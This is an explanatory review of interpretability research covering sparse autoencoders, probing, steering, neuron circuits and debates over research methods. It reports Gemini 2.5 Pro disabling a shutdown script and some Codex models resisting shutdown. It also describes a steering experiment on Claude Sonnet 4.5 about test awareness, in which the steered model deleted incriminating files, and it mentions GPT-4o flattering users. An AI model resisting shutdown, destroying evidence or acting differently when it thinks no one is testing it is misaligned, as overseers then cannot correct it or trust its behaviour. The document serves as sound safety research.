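Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron responds to more than one concept, but if only one concept is present, the direction of the activation shows which. Real layers have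 thousands of neurons, and the scheme works as long as few of the possible concepts are present at once.

An SAE tries to recover these directions as the columns of its dictionary D. Its encoder computes how much of each entry to use for an activation h:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + c)$$

Training determines W and c, and σ sets small values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz plus a constant. The main designs differ in how they keep z sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of values for each activation, BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. After training, a language model usually reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it.

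Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labeled examples, so a laboratory can use as much text as it has the compute to process. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 dictionary entries for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours each on one GPU, and other teams have trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in every response. Once someone shares a trained SAE, anyone can search it for such directions.

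However, the sparsest description of the activations may not use the network's own features. If "red" and "square" usually occur together, a single entry for "red square" gives a sparser description than two separate entries.

### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the activations were made.

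When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

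These percentages look worse than they are because the features the SAEs found were mostly common ones. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The rare features still matter to someone looking for unusual behavior, and the reconstruction score barely reflects their absence.

### Freezing parts at random values

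Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had its decoder directions fixed at random. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (an angle of at most about 37 degrees). The third had its encoder weights fixed at random, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

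The interpretability test measured how accurately a language model could use the label of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) entry to predict which texts would activate that entry. Sparse probing tested whether a single entry could detect a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tested whether changing SAE entries could change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak.

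In the headline results, the handicapped versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. On probing they scored 0.69 to the trained SAEs' 0.72, and on editing 0.73 to 0.72. But the probing and editing scores come from different handicapped versions, as the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B show.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
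|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Every weakened version of the SAE did worse than the trained one on at least one test. Trained SAEs significantly outperformed them in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, although often by only a few hundredths.

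The version that scored best overall was also less random than it sounds. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a useful feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature closely, but it can match one partly. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even that limit allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a useful feature.

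The interpretability score depends only on when an entry activates, which the encoder determines. Training can therefore still shape most of what the score measures when the decoder is constrained. In a harder test with random encoder weights, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

These results are strong evidence against the metrics. If an SAE can score well with directions fixed at random, a high score doesn't show that its directions are the ones the network uses. In a later layer of Gemma, the editing test barely distinguished trained SAEs, which scored 0.51, from the handicapped versions, which all scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The evidence against SAEs themselves is weaker, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

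The same caution applies to TopK, whose handicapped versions also stayed competitive on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the setup was simple. But a test that can't distinguish learned features from random ones couldn't detect TopK's advantage even if it were real.

### Detecting a known concept

SAEs can be tested on a practical task without knowing what the true features are. If SAEs isolate concepts, a classifier built from a few SAE latents should detect a concept better than one built from the raw activations, at least when training data are scarce or misleading.

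Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help someone who already has the standard tools, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary classifiers, then chose again with SAE classifiers added to the list. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, and average accuracy on new examples fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers brought no meaningful average gain with few examples or very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

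In Google DeepMind's test on disguised harmful requests, SAEs did worse than a linear classifier. Smith and colleagues also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The linear classifier still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 entries could, but it did worse than the linear classifier on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

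The SAE did not capture all of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, AUROC on the new prompts fell by about 0.05. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case it would be hard to detect even with a perfect SAE. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs as detectors than against the existence of the features they find.

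### Steering, and the trouble with labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so it was zero if any rating was zero. The table shows averages across the four sites.

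| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It takes a few lines of code and 144 examples, and it beat the SAE at both detecting concepts and steering. Prompting steered far better than either, as expected for models trained to follow instructions. Integrated gradients detected concepts worse than guessing, so the SAE's poor results here are not a reason to prefer gradients.

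Most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection came from the automatic labels used to choose dictionary entries, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often described particular words rather than broader ideas. When they used labeled examples to choose an entry instead, the same dictionary's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing entries this way didn't improve steering, however, so an entry can detect a concept without being a good way to produce it.

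In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that some entries do steer well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with the entry whose activity best predicted it, removed entries that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting. Removing the filter for output effects made little difference. So entries chosen only because their activity predicted a topic could also make the model write about it, which is evidence that the model uses those directions or something close to them.

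The comparison with LoRA gives SAEs an advantage. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from concepts chosen because a dictionary entry matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen show that a dictionary contains some usable directions, but not that a user will find one for a particular concept.

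### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

SAEs would still be valuable if circuits were much simpler when described with SAE features than with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they were not, at least for a standard grammar task.

Earlier comparisons of SAE features with neurons often represented the neurons poorly. Each neuron in a layer computes a value, and the layer then mixes all the values into a shorter output vector. These comparisons used the coordinates of that vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neurons' values before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

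Switching from integrated gradients to RelP, the modified gradient method that did best in Pando, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. RelP holds attention patterns and certain other factors fixed during the backward pass. Where two quantities are multiplied, it halves the gradient to avoid counting the same effect twice. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". The team kept the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the activations of the others with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all the model's preference for the right verb, although the model has about 459,000 neurons at every position in the text. Removing those 200 eliminated nearly all the preference.

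The team also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which earlier researchers had studied with trained dictionaries. It found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to the groups in the dictionary-based study. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

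This removes a practical argument for SAEs, because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. It also agrees with MIB, where SAE entries were on average worse than neurons for locating known concepts. But it doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis, because a neuron can matter for verb agreement and still respond to something unrelated in other texts. A small circuit therefore isn't necessarily easy to understand. People chose the 23 neurons by reading their descriptions, and the other 234 were harder to summarize.

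### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Detection and steering tests start with a concept the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to name. A linear classifier needs examples of the concept it should detect, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts that a researcher can search for those that predict an outcome. Researchers have used SAEs this way to study which concepts make people engage with news headlines and which distinguish the parties' speeches in Congress.

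Smith and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and their harmful ones from HarmBench. One of the SAE entries that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained some questions, but every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a detector could have scored well by learning to recognize questions.

Nobody had been looking for this flaw, and Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed it with linear classifiers alone. They corrected the data before running the final comparison, so the linear classifier that beat the SAE had benefited from a correction that the SAE had prompted. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear classifier responded to most strongly. The case shows that SAEs can lead to discoveries, but not that they are the only or best way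 to make them.

The question-mark finding was also a discovery about a dataset, so for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the feature. Smith and colleagues note that an SAE for one model can help to check data meant for another. A researcher can confirm the finding by counting question marks. Claims about a model's reasoning need more evidence, because the features might describe patterns in the text that have no effect on the output. Even the handicapped SAEs in the sanity checks produced entries with sensible labels, such as words for people's kindness and other good traits.

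SAEs brought no reliable benefit in two tests that come closer to discovery within a model. In Pando, the task was to find a hidden decision rule, and in Anthropic's audit, it was to find a model's hidden motive. Both tests had an answer that could be checked, which most discoveries lack. Defenders of SAEs are right that detection and steering benchmarks leave discovery out, but they still need to show that people with SAEs find more real surprises than people who spend the same time using simpler tools.

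### Whether different dictionaries agree

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can learn different features, and a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If features depend this much on the training setup, they are unlikely to be the network's basic units.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a much longer list, and they prove that under certain conditions a limited dictionary will recover the most common ones. A larger dictionary should keep those and add rarer ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. A broad feature such as "Europe" might disappear in a medium-sized dictionary that has entries for individual countries, but it should return in a larger one.

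They tested these predictions with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector:

- About 70% of the features recovered by dictionaries of around 4,000 entries had a match in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, mostly shared none and never more than 15%.
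- For geography, species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes recovered broad and narrow features best, and some broad features did disappear and return.

This is the best answer so far to the criticism that sparse autoencoders are unstable. It is also a harder test to pass by chance than the scores in the sanity checks, because two dictionaries of independently chosen random directions would have almost no directions in common.

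The theory assumes that training comes reasonably close to the lowest possible reconstruction error. When training settles on a poor solution instead, adding more dictionary entries won't help by itself. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, a dictionary with all 3,200 true features could in principle have reduced the error almost to zero, but the trained SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained.

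Agreement between dictionaries also isn't evidence that the model uses the features, because different SAEs could consistently find a pattern that is present in the activations but has no effect on later layers. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings and did not test effects on a language model's output. A useful next experiment would be to train several dictionaries on the same language model and intervene on two groups of features, those that appear in all the dictionaries and those that appear in only one. Features in the two groups would need to be equally common, and the changes to the activations equally large. If the shared features changed the output as their labels predict more often than the unshared ones, stability across dictionaries would be a practical sign of which features the model uses.

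## What research taste should favor when choosing a method

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and methods deserve effort. Interpretability researchers depend on it heavily because decisive tests tend to come late. For example, Korznikov and colleagues published their randomized controls for SAEs more than two years after the papers that made SAEs popular. Since late 2025, several researchers have described what they think good taste is, and their advice leads to different methods.

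### Proxy tasks and the simplest method first

The Google DeepMind interpretability team starts from a goal, which it calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from acting differently when someone is testing them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team looks for a proxy task, such as suppressing that behavior in a current model that shows it. The team judges a proxy by asking whether success on it would make them more confident of progress toward the goal. Lower reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders didn't pass this check.

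The team then tries the easiest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and simple classifiers on activations. It develops something more complicated only if these fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it, so the team added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority. Gemini then complied every time, and the team stopped without examining any activations. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

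Curiosity can also drive a project, but the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests what the researcher found. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gives two reasons for such tasks in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers fool themselves easily, so they need to test whether an insight is true. A true insight can also be useless, so the test should bear on something that matters.

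### Steering Claude away from suspecting a test

The team's main example is an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Claude misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its good behavior was therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

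Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this suspicion by steering. They took pairs of short prompts, such as "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user". For each pair, they subtracted the activations at the end of the second prompt from those at the end of the first to get a direction that might represent being tested. They then pushed Claude's activations the opposite way at every token while it worked through the scenarios.

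They tried four of these vectors and ten SAE entries with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing any of the 14 made Claude mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehavior, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random SAE entries applied at the same strength produced no misbehavior, so the misbehavior wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

Google DeepMind reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which raised measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%. It found it striking that SAEs did no better despite the work put into them. This is good evidence that the simple method was sufficient, but the comparison with SAEs wasn't controlled. Anthropic scaled all the SAE entries to the same length but multiplied the prompt vectors by a constant, so their lengths differed. Some vectors may therefore have done better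 because they were longer. SAEs had also helped with an earlier step, by showing that the "fake or suspicious content" entry became more active on such scenarios during training.

Misbehavior also increased only in certain scenarios. It rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its vectors mixed awareness of testing with something related to ethics, or that steering had made Claude's reasoning worse. In one scenario, Claude refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers applied the vector. Claude may have suspected a test without saying so, or the vector may have done something other than remove suspicion.

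Claude's remarks can't settle this, because what a model writes about being tested can differ from what its activations indicate. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model, a direction in the activations separated test prompts from ordinary conversations reasonably well at the best layer. But a prompt's position along that direction barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. It was low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. Qwen3-32B did so in about 5% of its answers, and with so few cases even a perfect match would give a correlation of only about 0.39. Steering along the same direction could still make models mention tests more, so a direction can control a behavior without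 predicting when it will occur naturally.

The Claude experiment is better evidence for trying simple methods first than for starting from a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind, it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model to think it was in ordinary use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful along the way. A team that had set out to increase misbehavior might also have found a vector that simply made Claude behave badly. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's approach works partly because his team has unusually good taste and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

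### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of completely understanding how neural networks work, which DeepMind's team gave up. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and together they can suggest the wrong explanation. A proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

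Gao agrees with DeepMind's team that research needs feedback, but thinks it should come from stricter measures of understanding. For example, researchers can replace a component's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs as well, or test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure. Stricter tests also create an incentive problem, since a researcher who adopts one may do a lot of extra work for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

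Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. Earlier researchers found a circuit for the John and Mary task that had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they left the neurons unexplained. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models that they trained to have sparse connections. Gao guesses that the approach could be extended to existing models, while Google DeepMind sees no sign that such training will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

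One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is probably impossible because no person could hold that much detail in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Another reader thought full understanding was still worth aiming for because partial methods may stop working once people rely on them. If developers correct a model using a signal inside it, they may also select for models that hide the signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

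David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, defends research with no practical aim in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Bau points out that Galileo's telescope was valuable for spotting ships, and that there was no practical reason to point it at the sky. Bau thinks AI is worth studying simply because it gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. A reader objected that Galileo already had a serious question about the planets, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. So the example supports pursuing long-term questions more than it supports aimless exploration.

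Google DeepMind accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. Its argument is about which project the next researcher should choose, and it thinks curiosity-driven work is already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it, though it finds it hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious work is.

### Analysis that leads to better models

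Potts would judge methods partly by whether they help improve the model. His example is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, which helped researchers design better versions of an alternative to the transformer. He admits that favoring such methods could narrow the field, and he also wants deeper theory. His view differs from Steinhardt's proposal to train AI assistants on interpretability tasks, because for Potts improving the model can itself be the test of a method.

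Potts is less impressed by what interpretability has done for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

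Orgad and colleagues propose a broader standard, that a finding should let someone make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. For example, a finding could help a doctor decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, without changing the model. They also ask researchers, in a checklist, to carry out the proposed action themselves and show that it beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.

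### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh objects to that last requirement, arguing that interpretability research is judged by two standards, one for understanding a model and one for changing what it does. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but people who judge by task scores compare the results with prompting and other methods that don't need that effort. Over time, the projects that beat those methods survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Researchers end up slower than people who care only about the score, and unable to pursue understanding for its own sake. To avoid this, yogesh advises researchers to commit to one of the two standards.

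yogesh gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that could fail on both. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, and the description may include reasoning that never took place. These are real problems, but the example is weaker than it looks, since an NLA did help AI agents find a model's hidden motive in Anthropic's audit. The post has no data on which projects survive. Still, the pressure it describes is plausible. A correct explanation of why a model makes an arithmetic mistake may not fix the mistake any better than a calculator would, and a reviewer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

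Google DeepMind had already replied in its original post that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A method has to beat simpler ones if the project's purpose is to recommend it, but a researcher trying to explain something can instead test a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. Removing it had this effect, and the test doesn't require the method to beat prompting.

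Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could be responding to "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or to "man", which wouldn't. Testing sentences about female doctors or male teachers could show which, but correct predictions about sentences like those in the training data couldn't, however many there were.

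A successful prediction therefore shows understanding only if competing explanations would have predicted something else. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that success on a proxy task supports a larger conclusion only if researchers can rule out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. By this standard, the Claude experiment is good evidence that the vectors affect misbehavior but weaker evidence that they do so by removing suspicion. A more decisive test would apply the same vector in situations that Claude has no reason to find suspicious. If misbehavior rose just as much there, suspicion would be a poor explanation.

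The prediction test can keep the two scoreboards separate, but only if reviewers and employers give credit for predictions that don't improve any task score.

### Where the camps part

The disagreement about timelines is partly about dates, but more deeply about how much the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. Google DeepMind wants work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, though it says it would want frequent feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away. DeepMind expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's models, so it studies the most capable models available and regards results from GPT-2 as too remote unless there is a strong argument for them. Gao expects less resemblance and hopes to find principles in small models that will still apply to later systems. This affects the choice of method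 because exhaustive patching is feasible on small models.

They also value partial understanding differently. DeepMind's team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behavior, along with a long tail of messy rules that the team is willing to ignore. Ignoring those rules is reasonable when steering a model or finding the cause of a known failure. It is much riskier when trying to show that a model has no hidden goal, since the goal could be in the part that nobody examined. Gao's aim suits such claims better, although no current method can support them.

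People within the pragmatic camp also disagree about how far to trust proxies. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now". One reader of its post preferred to test methods on models deliberately trained to be difficult, because tricks that work today may fail on future models. The team prefers behavior that arises naturally, because models trained to be difficult can have quirks that don't generalize. Gao's measures are proxies too, since a circuit can pass a test of necessity and sufficiency on one set of prompts and fail on another.

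These positions all rest on experience and selected successes, not on comparisons between groups that followed different advice. Such evidence is a reason to try an approach but not to insist on it.

### Choosing a method for an eight-billion-parameter model

A researcher can follow most of this advice at once if the task is narrow enough. Suppose the task is to find the components that make Llama 3.1 8B accept a user's wrong suggestion. The procedure below combines the advice and experiments on patching, gradients and controls, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The running times are estimates for one H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed, with prompts of 50 tokens.

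In one prompt, a user asks whether the capital of Australia is (A) Canberra or (B) Sydney, and adds "I think the answer is B." The matching prompt ends with "I think the answer is A." Let M be the model's score for the wrong letter minus its score for the right one. If M is 2 after the wrong suggestion and −2 after the right one, switching the suggestion changes M by 4 points. The researcher writes 300 such pairs on different questions, varies which letter is correct, and sets aside 100 for the final tests.

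Before running anything, the researcher writes down the claim the experiment should support: "On two-choice factual questions, changing these components changes how far the user's suggestion moves the answer." The claim is about an intervention, so gradients alone can't support it. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching can't establish that a set of components is the only one that could do the job, so the researcher doesn't claim this. Following Lin and Liu's disclosure rule, the researcher also lists the assumptions, such as that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant route.

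The first baseline to try is adding "Ignore my guess" to the prompt. If that works and the researcher only wanted to stop the behavior, the project is finished. A researcher who wants to locate the components involved also needs a simple way to rank them, such as by how much their activations differ between the two prompts in each pair. This takes two forward passes per pair and no gradients, so a search method is worth using only if it does better than this ranking.

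**Granularity.** Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 neurons. Patching the attention output and the neuron output of every layer takes 64 runs per pair. Patching every head on 200 pairs takes about 205,000 runs, or roughly seven minutes, so the researcher doesn't need gradients to estimate the effects of heads. If a few heads account for most of the 4 points, the researcher can go straight to verification.

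Suppose instead that much of the effect comes from the neurons in several layers. Patching each of the model's neurons at all positions at once would take about two days for 200 pairs. Patching them separately at each position would take more than three months. Attribution patching would take a few seconds in either case.

The researcher uses gradients to score every neuron on the 200 search pairs, adds up each neuron's scores across positions, and keeps the 300 neurons with the largest averages. Integrated gradients would be a sensible second ranking, because the final test changes many neurons together. Zhang and Wang's screen, flag and fix method can identify estimates that need correcting. Many groups can spare two days of computing, so the researcher could also patch every neuron on 20 pairs, which would take about five hours, to see what the gradients missed.

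To verify the shortlist, the researcher patches each of the 300 neurons on the 100 reserved pairs, which takes about a minute, and drops those with no clear effect, either alone or as part of a group. Patching the remaining neurons together gives the main result. If M falls from 2 to −1, they account for 3 of the 4 points. The researcher then does the reverse, copying the neurons' activations from the wrong-suggestion prompt into the right-suggestion prompt to see whether M rises. Patching all the other neurons instead shows how much of the effect the shortlist leaves out.

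For a random control, the researcher draws 100 random sets of neurons. Each set has the same number of neurons from each layer as the shortlist, and the changes in activation are similar in size. If these sets move M by 0.2 points at most, a 3-point shift from the shortlist is specific to those neurons. If they often move it by 2 points, most of the shortlist's effect comes from disturbing that many neurons. Anthropic used random SAE entries for the same purpose in the Claude experiment.

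The neurons might still respond only to the letter the user mentioned, not to what the user believes. To tell these apart, the researcher can take activations from a prompt that says "I doubt the answer is B", which mentions the same letter but expresses the opposite opinion. Patching in these activations should lower M if the neurons carry the user's opinion, and barely change it if they carry only the letter. The test works only if the model answers differently when "think" becomes "doubt", so the researcher has to check that first.

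| Result | What the researcher should change |
|---|---|
| A line in the prompt stops the behavior, and that was the goal | Stop there |
| A few heads account for most of the effect | Skip the gradient search |
| Ranking by activation difference finds an equally good shortlist | Use that ranking instead |
| Gradient scores and single patches often disagree | Use integrated gradients or patch more neurons directly |
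| Single patches do little, but the whole set has a large effect | Search for combinations, for example with ProxySPEX |
| Random sets do nearly as well as the shortlist | Drop the claim about location |
| The "doubt" prompt has no effect through these neurons | Claim only that they carry the letter |

A researcher's next step after a successful result depends on their goal. DeepMind's team would probably ask whether the finding helps predict or prevent the same behavior in a more capable model. Potts would want to know whether it suggests a better way to train models. Given a list of 300 neurons, Gao would still want an explanation of what each one does and how they work together.

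The researcher could describe the behavior and write matched prompts, so the procedure uses neither an SAE nor an activation verbalizer. If the model changed its answers for no obvious reason, the researcher wouldn't know what to vary between prompts. They could then read the model's reasoning, and if that gave no clues, look through active SAE entries or a verbalizer's descriptions for possible causes. Once they found a specific candidate, such as the user's stated profession, they could write pairs that differ only in that detail and start again from the claim.
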